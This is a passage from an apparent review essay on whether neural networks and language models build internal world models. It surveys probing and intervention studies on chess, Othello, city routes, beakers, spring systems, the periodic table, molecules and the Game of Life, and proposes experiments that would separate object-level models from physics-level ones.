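Even the better network tends to confuse states that allow the same next moves, as the Othello networks did on the inductive bias probe. It represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal.

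### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours can miss rare weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them in 24 transformers trained on chess. The networks trained on the largest collections of games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. In the test, each network played black and always made its top-rated move. The opposing program made only legal moves, choosing each one to maximise the probability the network gave to an illegal reply.

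Every network failed in some of its 1,000 games. For those trained on random games with ordinary next-token prediction, the failure rates were:

| Training games | Against random moves | Against the strongest opponent | Strongest opponent, illegal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 85.4% | 99.9% | 69.5% |
| 10 million | 67.3% | 97.2% | 44.5% |

The last column is lower because a network also failed if it wrongly predicted that the game was over. That is an error, but it is weaker evidence that the network hasn't learned how the pieces move. If only illegal moves count as failures, twenty times as much data roughly halved the failure rate.

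A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much better, failing in slightly under 40% of games against the strongest opponent. But it failed in 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had looked reliable because its sensible moves lead back to the kinds of position found in its training data.

They also changed what the networks learned to predict. Some networks trained on the full set of legal moves at each point, instead of only the move a player had made. With 10 million random games, these networks lasted an average of 81 moves against the strongest opponent, compared with 52 for networks trained the ordinary way, but eventually failed just as often. Many failed once a game became longer than any in the training data. Other networks had to report the board as well as predict moves. They reported it almost perfectly, but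 this barely changed how often they failed.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of these networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves. In one test, the opponent tried to make the board as hard to decode as possible. For 86% of the illegal moves made by the network trained on 10 million random games, the decoded board showed that the move was illegal. The network apparently had the information and didn't use it. However, the researchers probed only the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into a choice of move, and they didn't edit the network's representation of the board as the Othello researchers did. Their results show that a network can make illegal moves even when a probe decodes the board accurately, but they are weaker evidence that the networks never use the board.

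### Familiar paths and broader training

Arguments about the level of detail in a network's world model usually concern its variables, such as atoms, speeds or everyday objects. The experiments with games and maps show that a network can represent the right variables and still apply the rules reliably only along familiar paths. A language model might represent the height of a table and the hardness of a floor, and predict ordinary falls correctly, but make mistakes after a long and unusual series of events. Finding a physical variable inside the model would therefore reveal little about the range of situations in which it applies physics correctly.

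The usual reply is that broader data and larger models will close the gap, and the evidence for broader data is good. Networks trained on random routes and random Othello games did far better than those trained on purposeful ones. But ordinary writing may be more like the shortest routes, because people mostly describe likely or interesting events and rarely record what happens when someone takes a series of pointless actions.

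Longer training and different objectives also seem to help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random Manhattan routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token prediction, their network scored 0.65 for compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. Another version also learned to predict its next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token, which rewards a network for keeping a compact summary of the past that it can update. Its scores were higher, at 0.71 and 95%. Predicting several tokens ahead improved both scores in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), but only the detour score in Teoh and colleagues' experiments.

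There is less evidence that size helps. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network trained on random routes avoided illegal turns on 96.7% of rides and the larger one on 91.5%, though the two may also have differed in how long they trained. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats to test whether language models from 2024 or earlier treated equivalent sets of clues alike. On this measure, called compression, the larger of two Llama 3 models scored 0.25 and the smaller one 0.18, a gap small enough to be chance. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.33. Current models are far more capable, so these scores don't show how consistently they would handle the same clues.

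## What has been found inside language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can list every state that a network trained on Othello ought to represent, but they can't do this for a language model, whose training text covers cities, kitchens, springs and molecules. Instead, they pick a variable that might help predict some kind of text, such as a latitude or the contents of a beaker, and look for it in the model's activations. They have found many kinds of variables this way, but have rarely shown that the models use them.

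### Places and dates

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the Llama-2 models the names of places and used linear probes to recover latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They also recovered dates, such as when historical figures died or when a newspaper printed a headline. Many readers took this as evidence that a model trained only on text had built a map of the world and a timeline of its history.

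Barenholtz's checks have since weakened the case for the map, because a place's country predicts its latitude better than a probe on Llama-2-7B did. Much of what such a probe decodes may therefore be the country, not the location within it. The same doubt applies to dates. Someone called Publius was probably a Roman, so a probe could put many people in roughly the right period from their names alone. Testing it on people from a single generation would be fairer.

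Even precise coordinates would only be a static map, because cities don't move. To test whether a model uses latitude, a researcher could take a story set in Buenos Aires in July and change the encoded latitude from 35° south to 35° north. If the model works out the season from the latitude, the characters should then be dressed for summer instead of winter.

### Objects that change during a story

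Following a story is harder than storing facts about cities, because the objects in it change. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) gives an old example in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, continued the conversation by having Janet say she would get Jack a top. The continuation stayed on topic and had the right person speak next, but it didn't reflect that Jack already had a top. Newer models get this passage right.

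In 2021, Andreas, Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye had looked for such states inside two small language models, BART and T5. Some of their texts described beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour one into another or mix the contents. Others came from text adventures, games in which the player types commands to open doors and pick things up. Their linear probe took the activations for one word and a short statement, such as "the door is locked", and scored how likely the statement was to be true at that point. They tested the probe on situations it had not seen.

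The probe recovered the full state of about 75% of the beakers. Assuming that no beaker ever changed would have been right 63% of the time, so the probe made only about a third fewer errors than that simple rule. In the text adventures, the probe got 95% to 97% of objects right, though simple guesses also did fairly well. It got every object in a situation right much less often.

The researchers also tested whether the models used these states. They took two texts in which different beakers had been emptied, and copied the activations for the emptied beaker from one text into the other. The model then tended to continue the text as if both beakers were empty. This is good evidence of a world model at the level of everyday objects, although only in small models and simple settings.

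Andreas suspects that such a model keeps, for each object, the most recent text about it and whatever that text implies. This would be enough to track the beakers, since each instruction names the beakers it changes. But in the story about the power cut and the electric kettle, no sentence connects the two, so a model that updated only the objects mentioned in each sentence would still represent the kettle as working.

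Andreas also argues that the most reliable way to generate a story, and perhaps the only fully reliable one, is to infer the state of its world, simulate how that state changes and describe the result. The beaker experiments support the inference step much more than the simulation step. They show that a model can represent the outcome of an instruction, but it may do so without simulating the pouring.

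### Energy in a row of weights

*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* describes a search for a quantity specific to physics. The researchers simulated three weights in a line, joined by two springs, and wrote the positions out as text. They gave this text and a description of the system to Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. For each of the next 32 time steps, they supplied the true positions of the first two weights and the model predicted the position of the third, with its own earlier predictions included in the text. Its predictions improved as the researchers lengthened the history from 32 time steps to 512.

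The researchers then looked for individual activations that rose and fell with the system's energy. The moving weights have kinetic energy, the springs store potential energy when they stretch or shrink, and the total stays the same without friction. Some activations correlated with each of these quantities, most strongly in the middle layers. Correlations with the difference between kinetic and potential energy were stronger in larger versions of the model. Longer histories also strengthened the energy correlations. Random numbers of a similar size produced no comparable correlation.

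Out of 500 simulated systems, the researchers compared 20 that the model forecast well with 20 that it forecast badly. The model's activations correlated more strongly with kinetic and potential energy in the good forecasts, and with the position of the third weight in the bad ones. However, the bad forecasts were mostly flat lines, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of failure.

The result for total energy needs particular caution. Total energy is constant within a run, so 20 runs provide only 20 different values to match, while a model of this size has thousands of activations per token. If the activations also stayed roughly constant within each run, the best of 5,000 unrelated ones would reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. The comparison with random numbers rules this out only if it used one random number per run, because each run has only one total energy.

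Activations that track kinetic energy also have a simpler explanation. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so an activation could track it just by registering how quickly the numbers are changing. A model would need the same information to continue a table of tides or ice cream sales. Running the experiment on similar-looking series that have nothing to do with physics would help separate the two explanations.

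To find out whether the energy activations affected the forecasts, the researchers calculated how sensitive the predicted digits were to each activation. In the middle layers, and only in the good forecasts, groups of activations that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to influence the digits more. This pattern did not appear for position. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but the researchers did not test whether changing the energy would change the forecast as physics predicts. They thought it was unclear how to build a direction in the activations that would raise or lower a physical quantity.

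Liao and Cao did swap energies in small networks, as with the pendulum, and some of their other tests were closer to the Qwen experiment. In networks that worked from a history of observations, as Qwen3-14B did, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.98, but the swaps had almost no correlation with the next prediction (0.02). They got a similar result from Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained on simulated physical systems such as flowing fluids. At its narrowest layer, the R² was 0.92 and the correlation 0.06. A language model could likewise contain an accurate record of the energy without using it in its forecasts.

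A network may not build such a record if its task doesn't require one. When Liao and Cao trained a network to predict the next state of a wave, a probe recovered the wave's energy with an R² of only 0.13. When they trained a network on the same waves for a task that depended on energy, the R² was 0.99. Ordinary text includes both kinds of task, because predicting a physics textbook often requires calculating energy and predicting a novel almost never does. A search that uses only one kind of text could therefore easily mislead.

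### The periodic table as a spiral

Chemical elements are a convenient subject because their properties are well known and appear in many texts. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied how the Llama models represent the first 50 elements. In the periodic table, elements appear in order of atomic number, and those in the same column (or group) behave alike. Lei and Cooper tested whether the activations follow a shape that captures both facts:

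$$f=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ r),\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi g}{18}$$

Here $r$ is the atomic number and $g$ is the group number, from 1 to 18. Magnesium, with atomic number 12, is in group 2, so its angle is 40°. Calcium, with atomic number 20, is also in group 2, so it has the same angle and sits directly above magnesium. The elements form a spiral that returns to the same angle each time the chemical properties repeat.

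Lei and Cooper tested the spiral by calculating an element's activations from its place on the spiral and the activations of the other elements, without using any recordings of the model processing that element. They inserted these activations at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B while the model completed a sentence about the element's atomic number. More than 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct number. The method did poorly when they shuffled the atomic numbers or the angles, and when they applied it to a prompt about ordinary numbers.

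This is one of the better-tested results from a large language model, but the test covers only part of the spiral. The researchers asked the model for the atomic number, which is also one of the three coordinates they inserted. A stronger test of the chemistry would move an element to another group and check whether the model changed its predictions about how the element reacts.

Lei and Cooper also found that the model represents related facts together. A linear probe could recover an element's group from the early and middle layers equally well whether the prompt asked for the group or only for the atomic number. When the prompt asked only for the atomic number, the information about the group faded in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve several related facts about an element and then narrow them down to the one requested. Chemists discovered the structure in these facts, and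 physicists later explained it by the arrangement of electrons in atoms. But a model can learn that structure from printed tables and descriptions without representing an electron.

### Molecules written as strings

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text. In a notation called SMILES, ethanol is "CCO", which stands for a chain of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, and the reader fills in the hydrogen atoms. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-4B on 1,000 molecules in several notations. The researchers fitted linear probes for three properties: a molecule's weight, how strongly it prefers oil to water, and how much of its surface is electrically polar.

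The probes worked best with MolJSON, a notation that appeared after Qwen3-4B was released, so the model could not have memorised molecules in that notation and must have processed the descriptions it was given. The probes' success with weight means little, though, because a probe can estimate weight fairly well by adding up the atoms named in the text. For the other two properties, the model's written answers ranked the molecules much more accurately than the probes did. A linear probe on one layer can therefore miss much of what a model can work out by the time it answers.

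*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for science. Some were trained on chemical strings and others on the three-dimensional positions of atoms. To compare two models, the researchers checked whether molecules with similar activations in one also had similar activations in the other. Models trained on strings partly agreed with models trained on positions. General language models that received SMILES strings agreed with the three-dimensional models about as well as the specialised string models did.

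Edamadaka and colleagues point out that the small molecules in this comparison were all close to their most stable shapes, and the pattern of bonds largely determines such a shape. A model that represents only which atoms are bonded to which, and not their positions, can therefore rate similarity much as a three-dimensional model does. So the comparison doesn't show that language models have worked out the shapes of molecules from text. A plain string like "CCO" is also the same however the molecule twists, so a model can't determine from it which shape the molecule is in.

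The agreement also had limits. Nearly all the scientific models produced representations with little information when given structures very unlike their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode a universal structure of matter. This counts against the idea that good models of matter are all converging on the same physics, because physical laws apply just as well to unfamiliar structures.

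### Sums from approximate parts

A language model can get an exact answer to an arithmetic problem without following the method people learn at school. Researchers have found two kinds of number representation that a model could combine. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that linear probes can recover the size of a number from a model's activations, and that more flexible probes do no better. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes patterns that repeat as numbers increase, most often every 2, 5 or 10. A pattern that repeats every 10 can represent a number's last digit.

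Suppose a model has to add 48 and 37. The dial's ten positions are 36 degrees apart, so the 8 is at 288° and the 7 is at 252°. Turning the dial through both angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, so it points to 5. This gives the last digit of the answer but not its size. An estimate based on size might put the sum at about 83, give or take four. The only number between 79 and 87 that ends in 5 is 85, so the two incomplete methods together give the exact answer.

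Real models appear to do something like this. *Convergent Evolution* cites two earlier studies that found repeating patterns in the mechanisms models use for addition. In one, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that some parts of a model mainly estimated the size of the answer, while others computed features such as whether it was odd or even. A model that adds this way doesn't need to carry, which may also explain why removing the apparent "carried one" from Llama-3.1-8B barely affected its sums.

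*Convergent Evolution* reports that many kinds of model develop the repeating patterns, but only some encode remainders cleanly enough for a linear probe to recover, for example, a number's last digit (its remainder when divided by 10). The patterns alone therefore don't prove that a model can use them.

These results favour the partial-models view in one respect, since even a skill as narrow as adding two numbers can involve several separate mechanisms. But they also show that separate mechanisms can together produce a general ability, because the dial and the estimate work for pairs of numbers that never appeared together in the training data. Models may use similar mechanisms in other domains, since they also represent weekdays and months in circles, and the spiral of elements is a circle combined with a line.

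Physical calculations might work in a similar way. A language model asked how fast a mug lands when it falls off a table could give a good answer by combining a rough rule that higher tables mean faster landings with a few remembered examples. A researcher who searched its activations for the square root in the textbook formula $v=\sqrt{2gh}$ might find nothing. The language model would still have a usable partial model of falling, but it would calculate the speed differently from the textbook.

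### Stepping a world forward in text

Representing a state is only part of simulation. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a predictor, which gets one step right, from a simulator, which can chain steps together, respond to different actions and obey the domain's laws throughout. Simulation is much harder because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Chu and colleagues also note that the same system may be a predictor in one task and a simulator in another.

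Text games offer a simple test of this ability. In 2024 researchers had GPT-4 stand in for the program that runs a game. Given the current state and the player's action, it had to produce the next state. The researchers concluded that it was still an unreliable simulator. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AtomWorld*, set a similar task with crystals. The model receives a file that lists the atoms in a crystal and their positions, and an instruction such as to swap two atoms or move one towards another. It must then write the file for the altered crystal. The benchmark has 250 questions for each of ten kinds of change. An answer counts as correct only if the file is valid and the atoms are within half an ångström of their correct positions, about a third the length of a typical carbon bond. Lv and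 colleagues later added models from early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 generally did best.

Success fell sharply as the geometry became more complicated. When asked to rotate a group of atoms around another, models answered correctly less than 12% of the time. The task requires finding every atom within a given distance, turning each one by the same angle around an axis, and writing the new positions in the file's format. A model could explain the formula for a rotation and still make mistakes when applying it to many atoms. Stronger models released since then may do better.

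The meaning of these test results depends on how the model gets its answer, which it can do in at least three ways. It can answer directly, write out its reasoning first, or write a program and report its output. Lv and colleagues mainly tested models that reason in writing, without tools. They also built a simple version of DeepSeek, another language model, that could write code with a standard program library for materials. A few lines of code can rotate any number of atoms exactly. A model that succeeds this way has shown that it knows which operation to perform, but the program calculates where the atoms go.

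Written reasoning raises a milder form of the same difficulty. Qwen3-14B predicted the positions of the third weight without written reasoning, but it wrote each prediction into the text before making the next. The whole forecast was therefore a rollout with its state stored in the text, as it is in crystal files. Neither experiment shows a model advancing a hidden state through several steps within a forward pass, which the strongest version of the simulation claim would require.

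Mechanical puzzles have an additional problem, because a model can often answer them with a simple rule instead of working out the mechanics. For example, lifting a weight usually takes less force with more pulleys, so a model that only counts pulleys will often rank two arrangements correctly without calculating the tension in any rope. A test could expose this shortcut by adding a pulley that changes the direction of the rope but not the force needed. A model that counts pulleys will then wrongly predict that the lift takes less force, unlike one that calculates the tensions.

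### The same easy question four times

A model that consults a stable representation of a situation should give the same answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models for this consistency, using 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four, but several models got it wrong.

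The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best model scored 92.4% by this stricter measure, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. Even strong models sometimes solve a problem but miss a close variant, or miss the same problem on another try. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that the leading models improved a great deal on the exam over the previous six months.

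These results are better evidence about models' reliability than about whether they model physics. Only 16 of the questions concern everyday physical reasoning, such as gravity or whether objects still exist when out of sight. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still encode the fact that hot coffee steams. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail easy questions in general.

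Extra reasoning improved answers to the text questions, which are more relevant here, much more than answers to the visual ones. We would expect this if a model often has the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it in a quick answer. A model that answers inconsistently may therefore still represent the situation. For example, in the Manhattan network trained on random routes, Beckmann and colleagues could decode the taxi's correct intersection even when the network went on to make mistakes.

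### Physics when the atoms are in the prompt

The closest test of atom-level physics in language models comes from chemistry. The atoms of a molecule can rotate around some of its bonds, so one molecule can take many shapes, called conformers. Conformers with lower energy are more stable. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave 28 language models the coordinates of every atom in 30 conformers of a molecule and asked them to rank the conformers from most to least stable. They repeated this for 27 molecules. The models could reason in writing but had no tools and were not told the molecules' names.

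Semakin and colleagues compared the rankings with energies from quantum-mechanical calculations, using pairs of conformers with clearly different energies. If a model orders $C$ pairs correctly and $D$ pairs incorrectly, its score is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The models were compared with force fields, which are formulas chemists use to estimate energy from the positions of atoms.

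| Method | All pairs |
|---|---|
| UFF, a force field that leaves out electrical attraction | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 |
| GFN-FF, a general-purpose force field | 0.72 |
| MMFF94, a force field suited to these molecules | 0.93 |

A score of 0.67 means that GPT-6 Astra ordered about five pairs in six correctly. The ability is new, since models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly scored close to random. The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers, because Semakin and colleagues rotated the coordinates and included two molecules whose conformers were not in public data. The models also did badly when asked to recall the published energies.

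Much of the success came from one rule, that the conformer with more hydrogen bonds is usually more stable. A hydrogen bond is an attraction between a hydrogen atom on one part of a molecule and an atom such as oxygen on another. The rule held in 89% of the 805 pairs where one conformer had more hydrogen bonds, and several models ranked almost all of these pairs correctly. In the other 90 pairs, the conformer with more hydrogen bonds was less stable. GPT-6 Astra had the best score on these among the models that had learned the rule well, but it scored −0.72, which means it got about six in seven wrong. The GFN-FF force field scored close to zero on the same pairs, so they are hard, but consistently reversing the ranking is a clear sign that the models relied on a shortcut.

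The rule doesn't explain everything, because GPT-6 Astra still did as well as GFN-FF when both conformers had the same number of hydrogen bonds. Most models did better on molecules for which their explanations often mentioned hydrogen bonds, and had trouble where the energy depended on strain in a ring of atoms. Chemists have a precise concept of a hydrogen bond and a typical energy for one, but ring strain is spread over many small distortions whose combined effect can't be described as simply.

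Semakin and colleagues conclude that the models' physical reasoning inherits the strengths and blind spots of scientific language. The partial-models view would predict this, because a model that calculated energy from the forces between atoms should do no better with the forces that chemists describe most clearly. The written explanations are weak evidence, though, since they may not reflect how a model reached its ranking. One model mentioned hydrogen bonds less often when the prompt avoided chemical terms, but ranked the conformers about as well. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also did well on some molecules without mentioning hydrogen bonds, so they may have another method.

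Supporters of the physics-level view can point to the rapid improvement and argue that writing coordinates as digits puts language models at a disadvantage. *Nahual* (2026) makes this argument about molecular structure, where even the largest language models still lag behind much smaller specialised ones. It addresses the problem by giving each atom a two-part token, with one part for the element and the other for its position as three ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they replaced tokens with coordinates in the orbit experiment. If the format is the main obstacle, the errors are weaker evidence about whether text prediction can lead to physics.

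But the conformer test can't show that a language model represents atoms internally. The researchers supplied the atoms' coordinates, and the models could judge stability from a few coarse features derived from them, such as the number of hydrogen bonds. Ranking fixed shapes also doesn't require a model to simulate how atoms move over time. None of these studies looked for the positions of individual atoms in a language model's activations. Semakin and colleagues suggest probing and steering open models as a next step, but to study chemical concepts rather than atomic positions.

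The evidence from inside language models becomes weaker as the description becomes more detailed. Intervention experiments provide evidence that models encode the states of everyday objects, such as whether a beaker is empty, and a chart of the elements. For energy, the evidence consists of correlations and a measure of influence, but nobody has shown that changing the encoded energy changes a language model's forecast in the right way. Nobody has found atom-level state, but hardly anyone has looked. A search is practical when the prompt includes the atoms' coordinates, since a molecule with 20 atoms has only 60. A story that mentions coffee doesn't give the position of any molecule in it, so there would be no correct positions for a probe to find.

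## Experiments that could show the level of detail

Researchers know the complete state of a simulated world, so they can compare it with a network's representation of that world. They can't do this with a language model's representation of a real coffee mug, because nobody knows the mug's microstate. Some simulated worlds contain larger objects with laws of their own. A network could predict such a world from its smallest parts or from the larger objects, and researchers could find out which it does.

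### Cells and gliders

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) gives the rule for each step. A cell with exactly three live neighbours, out of eight, will be alive. A cell with exactly two stays as it is. Every other cell will be dead. This world has no other physics. Starting from five live cells, the rule produces:

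```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#...     .....     .....     .....     .....
..#..     #.#..     ..#..     .#...     ..#..
###..     .##..     #.#..     ..##.     ...#.
.....     .#...     .##..     .##..     .###.
```

After four steps the same shape appears one cell lower and one cell further right. This shape is a glider. As *Emergence Explained* points out, the rule contains nothing about gliders, but a glider still has a simple law of its own. If it starts at row $r$ and column $c$, then after $t$ steps (where $t$ is a multiple of four) its position is

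$$\left(r+\tfrac{t}{4},\; c+\tfrac{t}{4}\right)$$

A glider at row 10, column 10 will therefore be at row 20, column 20 after 40 steps. Computing this position cell by cell on a 64-by-64 grid takes 163,840 updates, while using the glider's law takes two additions. The law stops working when the glider hits something.

The cells are like atoms here, and the gliders are like mugs. An experiment could exploit this by training three identical networks on the same games, described in different ways. (This design is a proposal.)

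- The first network reads complete grids, one step after another.
- The second reads only sentences about objects, such as "A glider at row 10, column 10 is heading down and right. Forty steps later it is at row 20, column 20."
- The third reads mostly sentences about objects, plus a few grids that show a single step. This is the closest to ordinary writing, which is mostly about everyday things but includes some physics textbooks.

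The researchers would then ask questions whose answers differ between the two levels. They could show the first network the glider from step 0 with its top cell missing. Under the rule, the remaining four cells turn into a ring of six within three steps, and the ring never moves. If the network applies the rule to cells, it should predict the ring. If it has learned to recognise gliders, it may treat the damaged one as a glider and predict that it will travel down the grid. The second network has never read a grid, so the researchers would test it on collisions that its training sentences left out, because the cell rule determines the result of every collision but the glider's law doesn't cover collisions.

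Testing longer predictions would also help show which method a network uses. Simulating every cell takes ten times as many updates to predict 40 steps ahead as to predict four, while applying the glider's law takes the same amount of computation for both. If a network with few layers predicts a lone glider equally well any number of steps ahead, it is probably using the glider's law.

Finally, researchers could intervene on the network's activations. In the Game of Life, the effects of changing one cell can spread by only one cell per step in each direction, so after four steps they must lie within the nine-by-nine square centered on that cell. If the network computes with cells, changing one encoded cell should alter its predictions only inside that square, and as the rule requires. If it computes with gliders, changing a glider's encoded heading should make the network predict the whole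 glider in a different place.

If the strongest physics-level view is right, even the second network will learn about cells, given enough sentences, because cells produce everything the sentences describe. If the partial-models view is right, that network will learn how gliders move and memorise some collisions, but fail on new ones. The third network could plausibly use the glider's law in open space and the cell rule near a collision. That would support the intermediate position, that a network adds detail where doing so improves its predictions.

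The sentences may not contain enough information to identify the cell rule. A variant called HighLife has the same rule except that a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive. No dead cell around a lone glider ever has more than five, so gliders travel identically under both rules, and sentences about lone gliders could never distinguish them. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) makes the general point that several sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well. The researchers can check for this problem here because there are only 262,144 rules in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and its number of live neighbours, so a computer can test which of them agree with every training sentence. If several do, the second network's failure to find the right one is weak evidence about what networks can learn.

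### What networks have learned about automata so far

Nobody seems to have trained a network on descriptions of objects in the Game of Life and then looked inside it for representations of cells. But researchers have done a lot of related work on the Game of Life and other cellular automata.

The cell rule was once surprisingly hard for small networks to learn, but is now much less of a problem. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes LifeGPT, a 12-layer transformer that trained on 10,000 random boards and perfectly predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new ones. A related system, AutomataGPT, trained on 100 different rules and predicted the next step with 98.5% accuracy for rules that were not in its training data.

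High accuracy on single steps or cells can hide serious errors. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, one network got 96.3% of cells right under unfamiliar rules, but only 18.9% of its eight-step predictions were completely correct. Each prediction covered 512 cells, so a small error rate left most of them with at least one wrong cell.

Gliders in a network's output also don't show that the network represents gliders. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a network of logic gates that learned the rule of the game perfectly, using 336 active gates. When the researchers ran the network on a larger grid, gliders appeared and moved correctly. But the network calculates each cell's next state only from the three-by-three patch around that cell, so no part of the network tracks a glider from step to step. A language model could likewise write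 a convincing story about an object without representing the object as a reader would.

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) gives the best evidence that a network can compute a world's next state within one forward pass. Each world was a row of 20 cells, and a cell's next state depended on its current state and those of its two neighbours on each side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and the test used rules that were not in the training data. Given ten rows, a four-layer transformer predicted the next row with 96% of cells correct. When Burtsev trained it to predict two rows ahead, accuracy fell to 80%, and for rows further ahead it fell below 75%. Giving the network the rule made it almost perfect for the first two rows, but accuracy still dropped to about 75% for the third and fourth. The network therefore had trouble applying the rule repeatedly,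 even when it didn't have to work the rule out.

Burtsev then varied the number of layers in networks that predicted four rows at once. They needed two layers to predict one row ahead, at least four for two rows, seven for three and ten for four. We would expect this if a network applies the rule once every two or three layers, which would be a rollout inside a forward pass. Burtsev measured only accuracy, so a natural next step would be to probe the middle layers for the intermediate rows. If those rows appear in order, and changing one changes the final prediction to match the rule, the case for a rollout would be very strong.

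Predicting a world's future doesn't always require a rollout of every step in between. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* also compares the Game of Life with billiards, using networks that gradually turn noise into a prediction. The networks either generated all eight future frames together or finished each frame before starting the next. For billiards, the two methods got 99.2% and 100% of predictions entirely correct. For the Game of Life, finishing one frame at a time raised the figure from 42.2% to 99.9%. A billiard ball's later position follows directly from its current position and speed, but predicting the Game of Life requires working through the steps in between.

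Finzi and colleagues also found some indirect evidence that networks without enough computation to apply rule 54 work with its travelling, glider-like shapes instead. They inferred this from the networks' losses and the amount of structure the networks had learned, without looking inside them. They expect the same in the Game of Life, where an observer with limited computation could learn the common shapes, their speeds and what happens when they collide. The number of shapes worth learning would keep growing with the size of the board, even though the rule stays the same. If Finzi and colleagues are right, a network trained on full grids could learn many partial models of a world that has one simple rule.

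Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested looking for such objects by starting with a correlation in a network's predictions and searching for the reason behind it. In the Game of Life, for example, two distant cells might tend to come alive 40 steps apart because gliders pass from one to the other. Tracing the reason should lead to whatever inside the network represents the glider. Christiano chose the Game of Life because it is much simpler than real physics.

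### Three falls with matched descriptions

Language models can't be trained from scratch for every test, but researchers can write passages that separate the everyday description from the physics. Consider three accidents:

| Accident | Height | Landing speed | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug falls off a table on Earth | 0.75 m | 3.8 m/s | 0.39 s |
| A mug falls off a table inside a Moon base | 0.75 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.96 s |
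| A mug falls off a balcony inside a Moon base | 4.5 m | 3.8 m/s | 2.4 s |

The first two accidents have the same everyday description but different physics. The first and third look very different but have the same landing speed, because the Moon's weaker gravity makes up for the extra height.

In this proposed test, researchers would give a language model all three passages, with the same mug and the same kind of floor, and compare the probabilities it gives to "shattered". A model that uses landing speed should give similar probabilities for the first and third accidents and a lower one for the second. A model that has learned only that things fall gently on the Moon would probably give low probabilities for both Moon accidents. A model that judges only by height should give the highest probability for the fall from the balcony. If a character tries to catch the mug, a model that simulates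 the fall should also give her a better chance in the third accident than in the first, because the mug takes six times as long to land.

The researchers would then check whether the activations group the passages the same way the predictions do. Any change in wording changes the activations, so the researchers would need control passages, such as one in which the mug falls off a table in a London café called The Moon Base. They would also need many pairs of passages, since a model might have read about mugs on the Moon.

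A similar experiment tests visual prediction. Two sealed tins can look the same when one holds thin broth and the other holds the same broth frozen solid, but the liquid one rolls down a ramp faster. In 2026, researchers working on AI for robots built benchmarks that keep the visible scene fixed and vary hidden physics of this kind. They showed that models trained to predict future observations can mispredict what happens when a robot acts, recommend actions that can't work, or approve unsafe ones.

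These failures don't show that the models lack physics, because no predictor can tell apart two scenes that look identical. In a fair test of a language model, the text has to include the hidden difference somewhere, perhaps several pages earlier. The same researchers argue that a robot should use the simplest model that preserves the distinctions a question depends on. This is good engineering advice and favours partial models, but it doesn't show which kind of model a network learns by itself. Nobody seems to have run the matched test on a language model's activations.

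### Textbooks from worlds with other laws

Hubinger and colleagues proposed giving a language model an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook, changed so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction, continue the original textbook as if the seven were a misprint, or give the correct physics for seven dimensions. They mainly wanted to know whether models take unusual conditions seriously or treat them as errors, but the test could also give evidence about how a model represents physical law.

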